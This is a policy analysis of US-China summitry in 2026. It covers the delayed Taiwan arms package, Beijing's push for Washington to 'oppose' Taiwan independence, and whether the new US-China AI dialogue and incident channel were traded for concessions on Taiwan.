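Xi was due at the White House on September 24. On September 12, the Japanese news agency Kyodo reported that Beijing had threatened to cancel the visit if the United States approved new arms sales to Taiwan. Ten days later, three people familiar with the preparations told Reuters that Xi would probably bring up the August 17 Communiqué, in which Washington said it intended to reduce the sales gradually. Xi might raise it at the US National Archives, according to *China's Xi expected to press Trump to halt Taiwan arms sales* (Hunnicutt, Lee and Blanchard, 2026).

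Beijing reportedly wanted an end to new approvals, and O'Connor and colleagues note that Xi was also expected to ask Trump to pause sales already being delivered. That would have affected the F-16s and other weapons in the $30 billion backlog, some of which Taiwan had been awaiting for years.

In one of the two reported demands, Beijing cited the communiqué, so it could claim that it was asking only for what Washington had promised in 1982 and did not have to offer anything in return. In the other, it threatened to cancel the meeting. Trump and Xi planned four meetings in 2026, so Washington nearly always had another one to protect. After the September summit, analysts told Focus Taiwan that Washington might delay the sale for this reason (*U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings*, 2026). Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, could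 not imagine the package moving forward before early 2027.

Others were lobbying Trump for the sale. Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of Anduril, a weapons maker that does business with Taiwan, reportedly raised the package with Trump, Vice President JD Vance and Rubio. On September 23, Rubio said the package was still under review while Washington compared its needs with its stockpiles and production capacity. Taiwan said the same day that it was confident sales would continue, according to ABC News' *Taiwan watching closely as Xi and Trump meet* (2026).

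Neither government's readout of the September summit mentioned arms sales. A few days later David Perdue, the American ambassador to China, said that Trump had described selling weapons to Taiwan as routine and asked Xi whether China would like to buy some too (Finley (2026), in *White House jokes that Trump could sell weapons to China and Taiwan*). Trump confirmed that he had mentioned it. The United States has largely banned arms exports to China since the Tiananmen killings of 1989, so the offer was hardly serious. But if Perdue's account is right, Trump told Xi that the sales were normal business, which is closer to the traditional American position than anything he said in May.

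On September 7 the first two of Taiwan's new F-16s took off from Hawaii, but they turned around and landed there again. They stayed until after the summit and reached Taiwan on October 2. The delay was probably not a concession, although it looked like one. O'Connor and colleagues attribute it to maintenance and bad weather, and do not think the administration was holding the jets back.

### Shortage or leverage

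The administration says it is holding the package because of demand for American munitions, and this explanation is plausible up to a point. Kuo Yu-jen, director of the Institute for National Policy Research in Taiwan, told the Associated Press that some of the missiles approved for Taiwan were being used in the Iran war and that the United States could not build many more quickly. He did not consider the delays political (Wu and Lai (2026), in *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet*). Some of the stalled sales had been waiting since before Trump took office.

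But a shortage explains slow delivery better than it explains the lack of notice to Congress. Doshi points out that the new weapons would not come out of American stocks and would not reach Taiwan for years, and that firm orders give manufacturers a reason to expand production. Washington also kept approving sales of similar weapons to other countries. O'Connor and colleagues report that it notified Congress on October 2 of a sale of 2,020 Javelin missiles to Egypt, and on October 30 of a sale of 500 Patriot interceptors to Ukraine. Congress received no notice of a sale to Taiwan in September or October. Ukraine's need is more urgent than Taiwan's because it is at war, but Egypt's is not.

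Trump himself told Fox News that the package depended on China, not on missile production. Most likely, real shortages gave the administration a respectable reason for a delay that Trump also wanted for his dealings with Xi. It is less clear what he hoped to get in return. AFP's account stresses the trade truce, which a record arms sale could threaten, and Trump has never publicly tied the package to AI or nuclear weapons.

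Beijing can benefit from the delay without agreeing to anything. The German Marshall Fund writes that China sees the hold as proof that it has a say in the timing of American arms sales, if not a veto. It also warns that the longer the hold lasts, the angrier Beijing will be when it ends. The hold also becomes harder to lift over time, because an approval that would have been routine in January now looks like a decision to confront China.

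### Where the package stands in December 2026

More than six months ago, Trump promised a decision on the package "over the next fairly short period of time." He had still not approved it on November 19, when he met Xi in Shenzhen, and there has been no report of a formal notice to Congress since.

The administration may submit the arms package to Congress in smaller parts. An American official said in the autumn that the chances of this "have gone way up", according to eNCA. The German Marshall Fund recommends this approach, starting with a small sale. Some officials in Taipei do not mind how Washington bundles the weapons as long as they arrive. Splitting the package would replace one record-breaking announcement with several modest ones, which might provoke Beijing less. It would also let Trump approve the cheaper items while still holding back the Patriots.

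## What Washington says about Taiwan independence

For decades American officials have said that the United States "does not support" Taiwan independence. Xi wants them to say that it "opposes" independence. An American president could make that concession in one sentence, whereas holding back an arms package, which Beijing also wants, deprives American manufacturers of orders and annoys Congress.

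"Does not support" means Washington will not help bring about independence. It leaves open whether Taiwan ends up independent, part of China or something in between, as long as the two sides settle it peacefully. If Washington said it "opposes" independence, it would be siding with Beijing on the outcome, because it would be against independence even if Beijing and Taipei agreed to it, and it has no matching objection to unification.

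American officials already oppose "unilateral changes to the status quo". A formal declaration of independence by Taipei would be one, so a president could present a statement opposing independence as just a clarification. But under the existing policy, officials also oppose a Chinese attack or blockade, and their objection is to how Taiwan's status might change, not to any particular final status.

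If Washington opposed Taiwan independence without defining it, Beijing would apply its own definition. Lai says that Taiwan is already a sovereign country, and his party sees no need to declare independence. Beijing calls that position "Taiwan independence" and calls Lai a separatist for holding it.

### What the stronger word would change

The Taiwan Relations Act ties US arms sales to Taiwan's defensive needs, so no law would require Washington to stop them if it opposed independence. But Beijing could then argue that the United States was arming a government whose aims it had just rejected. Jennifer Welch, who handled China and Taiwan at the National Security Council under Trump and Biden, says that opposing independence "implies an active effort to contain what Beijing sees as pro-independence forces" (Gan and Jiang, 2026, *Xi Jinping pushes Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in rare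 call*). Reducing arms sales would be an obvious way for Washington to show such an effort.

If Washington said it opposed independence, Taiwan's place in international organizations would also become harder to defend. "Does not support" lets the United States back Taiwan in bodies that do not require statehood, such as APEC, whose members are economies. At the Shenzhen summit, Taiwan's envoy, the Acer founder Stan Shih, shook hands with Trump and Putin. AsiaOne's *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026) reports that a deputy head of Taiwan's National Security Council went with him, a rare trip to China for such a senior official. Washington also wants Taiwan to have a voice at the World Health Organization's annual assembly. Beijing treats much of this activity as a bid for separate statehood, so American diplomats would have to explain why they were helping with something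 their government opposed.

The effect on deterrence is more disputed. Whether the United States would fight has always depended partly on who starts the crisis. The Foreign Policy Research Institute says Trump's complaints in May 2026 about Taiwan "going independent" suggested that he might blame Taipei for a war and stay out of it. An official policy of opposing independence would make it easier for him to do so. If China cited a Taiwanese step toward independence as its reason for attacking, it could say that Washington had objected to the same thing.

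The stronger word might instead make war less likely. If Beijing would use force mainly to stop Taiwan from leaving for good, a firm American position against independence would give Xi less reason to think time was running out. But this assumes he would be content with preventing independence, and at Woodside he told Biden that the two countries would eventually have to move toward "resolution".

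### From the three noes to the 2025 fact sheet

Kissinger and Nixon had disavowed Taiwanese independence only in private. Bill Clinton was the first president to do so openly, at a public discussion in Shanghai on June 30, 1998. He said that the United States did not support independence for Taiwan, did not support "two Chinas" or "one Taiwan, one China", and did not believe that Taiwan should belong to any organization that required statehood. Commentators called these the "three noes".

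Clinton's officials said he had only repeated existing policy, and lower-ranking officials had indeed made all three points before. Congress still took his remarks as a retreat. Within three weeks the Senate voted 92–0 and the House 390–1 for nonbinding resolutions that reaffirmed American commitments to Taiwan.

At Woodside in November 2023, Xi privately asked Biden to say that the United States "opposes" Taiwan independence, rather than that it "does not support" it. The Chinese readout of the summit did not include the request. According to Reuters, Chinese officials raised it again in the following months. The Americans declined to change their wording. Xi repeated the request in Lima a year later, and that time Beijing published it.

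In February 2025, under Trump, the State Department updated its public fact sheet on relations with Taiwan and removed the sentence saying that the United States did not support independence. It also loosened the third of Clinton's noes by replacing the condition about statehood with support for Taiwan's membership in international organizations "where applicable". The department called the update routine. Beijing demanded that Washington reverse it and, according to Gan and Jiang, privately asked the Trump administration that year to declare that it "opposes" independence.

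The deletion of the sentence from a web page was a smaller gain for Taipei than it looked, because Washington had not said that it supported independence or that the old position no longer applied. Biden's State Department had removed the same sentence in May 2022 and restored it within weeks.

### The wording at the 2026 summits

Trump did not adopt Xi's wording on Taiwan independence in Beijing in May, but he came close informally when he told Fox News that he was "not looking to have somebody go independent". The Foreign Policy Research Institute reports that Cheng Li-wun, the KMT chair, treated his comments as opposition to independence and welcomed them as a "relatively positive first step". The White House fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers beef, poultry and 200 Boeing aircraft but does not mention Taiwan.

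At the White House on September 24, Xi asked again, saying he hoped the United States would "adhere to the correct position of opposing 'Taiwan independence'", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's readout, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Gan and Jiang describe this as his first public call for Trump to change the American position. Chinese state media published his remarks on Taiwan hours before the rest of the readout.

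The word "adhere" is misleading because the United States did not hold the position Xi urged it to keep. If no American official objected, Beijing could later claim that Washington had opposed independence all along.

Xi also said that American opposition to independence would lay a foundation for "strategic cooperation". Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thought Xi was trying to tie this opposition to "constructive strategic stability", the slogan both governments adopted in May to describe their relations. If Xi succeeds, Beijing could accuse a president who continues to say only that the United States "does not support" independence of breaking an understanding he has already accepted.

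There is no sign that Trump agreed. Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026) reports his remarks on the visit, trade and AI, but none on Taiwan. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists the agreed results, including two giant pandas for Atlanta's zoo, and none concerns Taiwan. Beijing would very likely have publicized it if Trump had given Xi the word he wanted.

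The American fact sheet on the September visit does not mention Taiwan either, according to Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Biden's White House also left "does not support" out of its readouts, but it published other statements on Taiwan that Taipei's foreign ministry could quote. Trump's fact sheets contained none, and the only official account of what the two presidents said about Taiwan came from Beijing.

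Taipei had to look elsewhere for reassurance. On September 25 its foreign ministry accused Beijing of "distorting facts" (Focus Taiwan, *MOFA rejects Xi remarks on Taiwan during U.S. visit*, 2026). The same day the American ambassador to China said that U.S. policy on Taiwan had not changed (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). Two days later Deputy Foreign Minister Chen Ming-chi said that Beijing's push for Washington to use the word "oppose" about Taiwan independence had failed to change that policy (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi summit*, 2026). He based this on public remarks by American officials and on unofficial diplomatic channels, according to Focus Taiwan's Japanese edition.

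According to Beijing's account, Trump gave his answer in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that "The United States does not support 'Taiwan independence,' Trump said." Two months earlier, Xi had asked for the stronger verb, "oppose." The difference is as clear in Chinese as in English, so Xinhua's use of the weaker wording is good evidence that Trump did not say "oppose."

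Xinhua's English text also weakens one reason for thinking that Xi was satisfied. In it he says only that the United States "should do the right thing" on Taiwan, while the Chinese embassy's version includes the word "keep".

Taipei disputed even the weaker phrase. Chiu Chui-cheng, the head of the Mainland Affairs Council, said on November 20 that initial checks had found the report of Trump's words to be untrue and that it was up to the Americans to explain. Zhang Feifei and Guo Yuandan (2026) reported his remarks in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper with good reason to make Taiwan's government look panicked. Still, Chiu had a motive to contest the phrase, because after February 2025 Taipei could hope that Washington had dropped it for good, and now Trump had apparently said it to Xi in person.

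Clinton said such things openly in 1998, and Biden did so in January 2024, hours after Lai's election. Zheng Jian, a Taiwan specialist at Xiamen University, was therefore wrong to tell the newspaper that American officials used to say them mostly behind closed doors. In Shenzhen, Trump seems to have returned to his predecessors' position, which is slightly worse for Taipei than the 2025 fact sheet but gave Xi much less than he had asked for.

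### Why the change is tempting, and why Taipei fears it

New wording on Taiwan independence can look like an easy concession to an American negotiator. A tariff cut hurts some American industry, and looser chip controls would give China substantial computing power. New wording requires no money, vote in Congress or advance notice. The president can use it at a news conference, and his staff can insist the next day that policy has not changed. Beijing has asked for the new wording at least four times since 2023, so China might offer a good deal in return.

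Taipei expects that a change in Washington's wording on independence would harm Taiwan long after the summit. Beijing would quote the new sentence at every later meeting, just as it still cites the 1982 communiqué. If a future president returned to "does not support," the wording Clinton and Biden used, Beijing would call it a step toward backing independence and could retaliate. China could withdraw its side of the exchange much more easily, as it showed when it broke off military contacts and nuclear talks. Welch expects that China would also use the new wording to undermine Taiwanese confidence in American support.

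The record gives some reason to doubt that such words are permanent. In a secret letter to Chinese President Jiang Zemin in August 1995, Clinton reportedly wrote that the United States would "oppose" Taiwan independence, yet in Shanghai three years later he said only that it did not support independence. The State Department has twice deleted "does not support" from its fact sheet. The Foreign Policy Research Institute doubts that any changes Trump makes to Taiwan policy would last long, because the next president may return to a more conventional approach. But a secret letter and a web page are easy to abandon, and no American president has yet had to take back a public declaration of opposition to independence.

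### Whether wording matters while arms keep flowing

Some people think this attention to verbs is excessive. They argue that Beijing judges whether it could take the island by looking at missiles, ships and American forces, and that a sentence in a readout changes none of these. What happened after Clinton stated the three noes in Shanghai supports their view. Two months later, in August 1998, his administration notified Congress of plans to sell Taiwan about $350 million in Stinger and Harpoon missiles and torpedoes. Taipei was not intimidated by the noes either. A year later, President Lee Teng-hui described Taiwan's relations with Beijing as "special state-to-state" relations.

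Friendlier wording from Washington has not guaranteed Taiwan weapons. In February 2025 the State Department deleted the sentence that Taipei disliked, but Trump still held back military aid that summer. The Foreign Policy Research Institute also notes that Trump's remarks often do not become policy, which is a reason not to read too much into any one of them. After the September summit, Taiwanese scholars similarly said that Washington's later actions would show what the summit meant for Taiwan (Focus Taiwan's *Trump-Xi summit leaves Taiwan questions open* (2026)).

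This argument is sound as long as the United States keeps supplying weapons. In 1998 Taipei could weigh an unwelcome American statement against a new arms sale. When Trump reportedly repeated part of that statement in Shenzhen, the $14 billion package was still on hold. Zhang Feifei and Guo Yuandan report that Chang Kuo-cheng, a professor at Taipei Medical University, warned afterwards that American security support could gradually become hollow. He cited the delayed arms and the obstacles to Lai's stopovers in the United States. With new sales stalled, Taiwan depends more on what American officials say, so a change from "does not support" independence to "opposes" it would do more damage than in 1998.

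## The AI agreements of 2026 and whether Taiwan was part of the price

On September 24, 2026, Xi asked Trump to oppose Taiwan independence, and the two presidents also discussed artificial intelligence. Within two days, their governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI-related incidents. Trump was holding back $14 billion in arms for Taiwan at the time. If the United States has ever made a concession on Taiwan in exchange for Chinese cooperation on AI, this was the most likely time.

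### An agreement to talk

The Beijing summit in May produced a promise of government talks on AI, but the White House left it out of a fact sheet that covered rare earths, Iran and North Korea. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices so that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed on May 19 that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue between the two governments.

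Bessent ranked the AI talks among the summit's three most important achievements and expected them to start within four to eight weeks, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Beijing's announcement gave no agenda or date. The two governments promised only to meet, and they had not held a second round in the two years after their 2024 talks in Geneva.

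Both governments had reasons to talk. Anthropic, an American AI company, had recently given a limited group of users access to Mythos, a model with formidable hacking abilities. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says that Chinese officials at first suspected American hype, then began to worry that American firms would keep such models from China while Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure stayed exposed. She thinks this gave Beijing a real incentive to agree on rules about misuse and crisis communication.

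Chinese specialists writing about the talks around the time of the summit set conditions. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted each side to share safety information on equal terms and said China would not accept rules "defined unilaterally by the US". She also warned Washington against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a broad agreement was unrealistic and proposed narrow ones, including a way to communicate about AI incidents. The newsletter's summaries of four such views include no request concerning Taiwan.

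The talks took four months to arrange. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that Bessent would lead the American side. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the two sides to do little more than agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

Chinese and US delegations met in New York on September 20, four days before Xi was due at the White House. Vice Premier He Lifeng, who handles trade with the United States, led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent brought the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is mostly about trade, with a single sentence on AI at the end. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according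 to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

### The incident channel

The White House published the results of Xi's visit late on September 25 in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The two countries set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", promised another exchange by November, and agreed on a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. Xinhua's English reports in September and November still called the technology "artificial intelligence".

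An exchange of views requires both sides only to attend. The channel could be more useful, since a country hit by a malfunctioning AI system might mistake the malfunction for a deliberate attack. But the White House did not say what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what either government would have to tell the other. Nothing published so far requires Beijing or Washington to use the channel.

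Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote straight away that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

On September 26, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the presidents had agreed to make good use of the AI dialogue and to prevent the misuse of AI together, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). He added that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths "rather than guard against each other", probably a complaint about American chip controls.

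CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. These may matter more to Taiwan than the AI channel, because the two militaries are most likely to need them in the Taiwan Strait.

### "Minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen

After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump told NBC that they both thought it "good to have at least minimum guardrails" for AI. He then said that "we didn't get into the definition" of "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

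Bessent made the result sound more substantial. He told CNBC on November 20 that the presidents had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI. Later in the interview he gave a much narrower rule, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes both versions. An AI system that chose individual targets on its own during a battle would break the broader rule but might satisfy the narrower one.

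Beijing's account does not confirm either version. Xinhua reported that Xi urged both countries to always keep AI under human control, but it did not mention the military or an agreement. In Lima in 2024, by contrast, the two governments published matching sentences on human control over nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen guardrails are therefore less binding than the statement Biden obtained in Lima, even though Bessent's version covers far more.

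### Reactions in Taipei

Taiwan's government had little information after the September summit. Reporters at the White House asked Trump and Xi whether they had discussed Taiwan, and neither answered, according to Focus Taiwan's *Trump, Xi mum when asked if Taiwan discussed in White House talks* (2026).

On September 26, Deputy Foreign Minister Francois Wu asked whether concessions on Taiwan would serve American interests. He said the United States itself needed military sales that let Taiwan defend itself and a Taiwanese chip industry that could keep supplying the world. AsiaOne's *Arming Taiwan an important US interest, Taipei official says after Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports that Taipei had been in "continuous communication" with Washington about the summit.

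That contact had not settled Taipei's main worry. When reporters asked whether the arms package might be delayed further because of the two Trump-Xi meetings still to come, Wu said, "Of course, if we can get guarantees, that would be best." For the moment, he said, Taiwan could only prepare, communicate and make requests.

Wang Hung-jen, a political scientist at Taiwan's National Cheng Kung University, found the outcome better than expected. Xi had apparently not raised arms sales directly, and Taiwan had not been the main subject. "Many things we thought would be very bad didn't happen," Wang said. Focus Taiwan reported that other Taiwanese scholars also saw few surprises. The relief partly reflected lowered expectations, since the arms package was still on hold.

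Deputy Foreign Minister Chen Ming-chi offered reassurances after the September and November summits, while the Mainland Affairs Council disputed Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen summit.

None of these officials or scholars discussed the AI dialogue, the incident channel or the guardrails in their reported remarks. Wu came closest when he mentioned chips, because Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that AI runs on, but he was arguing that the United States needs Taiwan. The AI agreements required nothing of Taiwan, which may explain the lack of interest. They could still affect it, though. The White House has not defined an incident, so Taipei cannot know whether an AI-driven attack on its networks would count as one.

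### Taiwan and AI at the same meetings

People who suspect a trade may mean any of three things. Taiwan may only have come up at the same meetings as AI. American restraint on Taiwan may have kept those meetings going and so made the AI agreements possible. Or Washington may have given something up on Taiwan in return for China's cooperation on AI.

The presidents discussed Taiwan and AI at the same meetings. In Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi's appeal on AI comes immediately before his warning on Taiwan. In September an American official confirmed that Taiwan had come up. David Perdue, the ambassador to China, told CNBC that Trump had "shown respect and listened to their side of that argument".

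Discussing Taiwan and AI at the same meeting proves very little by itself. Leaders who meet for an hour or two cover many subjects, and those in Shenzhen also included drug trafficking, online fraud and illegal immigration. Biden and Xi had discussed both Taiwan and AI at Woodside, and American policy on Taiwan did not change.

### Whether restraint kept the summits going

There is better evidence that American restraint on Taiwan helped to keep the summits going. After the May summit, Wang Yi said that the two countries could devote more energy to cooperation if Washington handled Taiwan properly, but that the whole relationship would otherwise be "in great jeopardy" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings*, 2026). In late August he asked Perdue to help "remove interference and overcome obstacles to high-level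 exchanges", according to AP (2026), though he did not name the obstacles in that sentence. Two weeks later Kyodo reported that Beijing was threatening to cancel Xi's visit over new arms sales.

Trump sent no arms package to Congress, and Xi's visit went ahead. The AI dialogue partly depended on the visit. The New York session took place during preparations for Xi's arrival, and both governments announced the incident channel as an outcome of the visit. If Xi had not come, they would probably have delayed or dropped the channel.

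But nobody knows whether Xi would have canceled, because Trump did not test the threat. In December 2025 Trump had approved the largest ever arms sale to Taiwan, and China responded with military drills. Five months later Xi still received him in Beijing and agreed to the AI talks. Xi evidently wanted the meetings too. He met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power, according to Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

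So Trump's restraint on arms probably made the summits easier to hold, but they might well have taken place without it. He also had several reasons besides AI to want good meetings with Xi, so it does not follow that he held back the arms for the sake of AI.

### Tariffs, rare earths, Iran and good summits

Trade is the best-supported explanation for Trump's caution on Taiwan. In the summer of 2025, long before Washington and Beijing agreed to talk about AI, he reportedly declined to approve military aid for the island while he was seeking a trade deal. A trade truce now runs until January 10, 2027, and the two governments are discussing tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country. In Shenzhen, two weeks after the Republicans lost heavily in the midterm elections, Trump told Xi that he wanted China to "do more for our farmers". George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group,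 told Ng that a farm deal could help Trump politically in the agricultural states.

Rare earths are Beijing's strongest means of pressure because China dominates the supply of these metals, which manufacturers need for electronics, motors and weapons. Beijing had suspended its export controls on them until November 2026, and the White House's May fact sheet listed yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium among the minerals whose shortage China had promised to address. Triolo, writing for DigiChina, thinks the Beijing summit was mainly meant to confirm that neither side would escalate its controls on chips or rare earths, and that the presidents failed to confirm this. He also thinks the United States cannot quickly end its dependence on Chinese rare earths. An American president who fears losing those supplies has a reason to avoid provoking China over Taiwan, whether or not he cares about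 AI.

Iran is a weaker but still plausible explanation. The war there had disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, and China buys Iranian oil, so the United States was watching whether China would pressure Iran, as CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) notes. Trump mentioned the strait and Iran's nuclear program when he opened the Shenzhen meeting, but in May he denied asking Xi for a favor over the strait.

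Trump also seems to value the meetings for themselves. In Shenzhen he called Xi "my friend" and told him the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

These motives overlap, and outsiders cannot say how much each one mattered to Trump. AI was probably the least important, because cooperation on AI offered him no farm exports or relief from shortages, and he has spoken more often about beating China in AI than about working with it. Bessent called the AI agreement in Shenzhen a major achievement, but he was describing the trip afterward, when there was no new trade deal to announce.

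### Whether Taiwan paid for AI cooperation

The timing of the arms hold is hard to reconcile with the idea that Trump offered it in exchange for AI talks. The White House was already delaying the package in February 2026, and Washington and Beijing did not agree to the talks until May, after Mythos had made the subject more urgent. Nobody was negotiating a dialogue when the hold began, so Trump could not have started it in exchange for one unless he was preparing concessions in advance.

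Each month that he did not notify Congress was a new decision, and from May onward AI may have been one of his reasons for waiting. The timing is therefore evidence against AI as the original cause of the delay, but it does not rule out AI as a later one.

The official texts contain no exchange either. The table shows what each government chose to publish about the two subjects.

| Document | On AI | On Taiwan |
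|---|---|---|
| White House fact sheet, May | Nothing | Nothing |
| Wang Yi's briefing, May 15 | Nothing | The issue "affects the entire relationship" |
| White House fact sheet, September | A dialogue and an incident channel | Nothing |
| Wang Yi's briefing, September 26 | Use the dialogue and prevent misuse | Not named, but each side must respect the other's "core interests" |
| Xinhua's report on Shenzhen, November 19 | AI must stay under human control | The United States "should do the right thing" |

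Wang Yi's May briefing comes closest of these texts to stating a condition, but he made cooperation in general depend on Taiwan, which would cover soybeans as well as AI. In 2024, Beijing's spokesman explicitly tied nuclear talks to arms sales. No Chinese official has publicly done the same with the AI dialogue.

The accounts of people who took part contain no hint of a secret bargain, though one could stay hidden, as Kissinger's promises of 1971 did for decades. Trump said in May that the arms package "depends on China" but did not mention AI. Perdue said in September that policy on Taiwan, including on the Taiwan Relations Act, had not changed. American officials would have a motive to hide a trade, so their statements are weaker evidence than Beijing's silence. Chinese officials would have an interest in publicizing an American concession on Taiwan, as Wang Yi tried to do in May when he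 told reporters that the United States "does not agree with or accept Taiwan's moving toward independence", though he called this only "our impression".

The negotiators were also the wrong people to make such a deal. Bessent, Greer and He Lifeng are economic officials who discussed AI during trade consultations. If they linked it to another issue, the obvious candidates were tariffs and chips. Only the presidents could easily have brought in Taiwan.

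It is also hard to find any change in US policy on Taiwan when the AI agreements were made. The arms package was on hold before May and remained so after September and November. In Shenzhen, Trump reportedly kept to "does not support" on independence, the same wording Perdue had used on television in September. If Beijing had traded cooperation on AI for concessions on Taiwan, it would normally have gained something new, but it received no new concession in September or November.

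China also gave up little that was worth a concession in return. It agreed to a dialogue it wanted, a channel with no published rules, and guardrails that nobody defined. In Shenzhen, Xi asked for more cooperation on AI safety while Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Washington wanted the incident channel and help in keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, but after Mythos, Beijing had its own reasons to want both.

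Aidan Powers-Riggs, a China analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, gives a broader reason to doubt such a trade. He argues in DigiChina's forum that Trump "cannot downgrade U.S. support for the island without imperiling" American ambitions in AI, because they rely on Taiwanese chips. The argument is good against abandoning the island but weaker against small concessions. Delaying a missile battery would not stop chip production, so a president could easily believe that the delay risked nothing.

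Feifei Hung of the Asia Society Policy Institute is more pessimistic in the same forum. Hung writes that because Trump has used arms sales as leverage, Taiwan's fate increasingly depends on negotiations that exclude it. Taiwan's government restricts the export of the chipmaker TSMC's most advanced production technology, but this control does not give Taipei a say in what the great powers do with the technology. Hung is right about the risk, because Trump's words show that he regards arms sales to Taiwan as something to bargain with. However, the evidence does not show that he has exchanged them for anything on AI.

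Two developments could change this assessment. The governments agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, and if that plan listed AI cooperation alongside limits on arms sales, it would be the first written link between the two. Beijing could also suspend the AI dialogue, as it suspended nuclear talks in 2024, if Trump finally sends the package to Congress. That would show that Beijing had regarded American restraint as a condition of the dialogue all along.

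### Chip controls before Shenzhen

On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in data centers outside China, where Chinese companies had been able to rent the use of chips they could not import. Bessent said afterward that "the remote access has been curtailed".

Chinese officials had asked for relief from technology restrictions at the Geneva talks on AI in 2024. The Trump administration refused it at a very awkward moment, and the meeting went ahead anyway. This is strong evidence against the idea that Trump was giving Beijing whatever it wanted for the sake of a pleasant summit.

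Domestic politics also influenced the decision. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned over a relationship with an alleged Chinese spy, and looking lenient on chip exports that week would have hurt Trump politically. Earlier in the year, Trump had been more accommodating and had approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip one step below its best. American firms may still sell it there under license, but Bessent said that Chinese orders had been few because Beijing was trying to build up its own chip industry.

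The tougher line on chips also has a drawback for Taipei. If Washington will not offer China computing power, it has less to offer in any serious negotiation over AI, and Beijing will focus more on what Trump has already called negotiable. Trump has not been willing to offend Xi over arms for Taiwan at any time in 2026, though he was willing to do so over chips three days before a summit.

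## How Taiwan's government and public judge American promises

Taiwan's officials must judge American promises without hearing the conversations in which a president might break them. They rely on what Washington tells them before and after each summit with Beijing, on supporters in Congress, and on what the American and Chinese governments publish. The public has even less information and is more doubtful than its government sounds.

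### How Taipei finds out what was said

Washington usually gives Taipei an assurance before a summit. In October 2025, a week before Trump met Xi in Busan, Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung told the legislature that the United States had "repeatedly" promised that its exchanges with China would not harm Taiwan's interests. When lawmakers asked whether Taiwan could become a bargaining chip, Lin would not say which American officials had given the assurance, the Taipei Times reported.

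On May 25, 2026, ten days after Trump left Beijing, Lin said that American officials had briefed Taiwan on the summit and told it that policy had not changed, according to the Taipei Times. Two people familiar with the matter had already told Reuters that Washington had privately given Taipei this message, according to the German broadcaster DW (2026).

The American Institute in Taiwan and Taiwan's office in Washington handle routine contact. More senior officials sometimes meet at the institute's headquarters near Washington, where Taiwan's foreign minister and the head of its National Security Council saw American representatives in 2023. Neither side likes to confirm such visits. In December 2025 Taiwan's foreign ministry said it had "no comment" on a trip Lin had reportedly made, and the State Department said it had "nothing to confirm", according to the Taipei Times. Discretion avoids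 a quarrel with Beijing but prevents Taiwan's public from judging how much access its government has.

Taiwan's supporters in Congress can tell Taipei which arms sales are pending, because committee leaders see planned sales before the formal notice. They know much less about when the president will act, and their predictions that the $14 billion package would come soon have so far been wrong.

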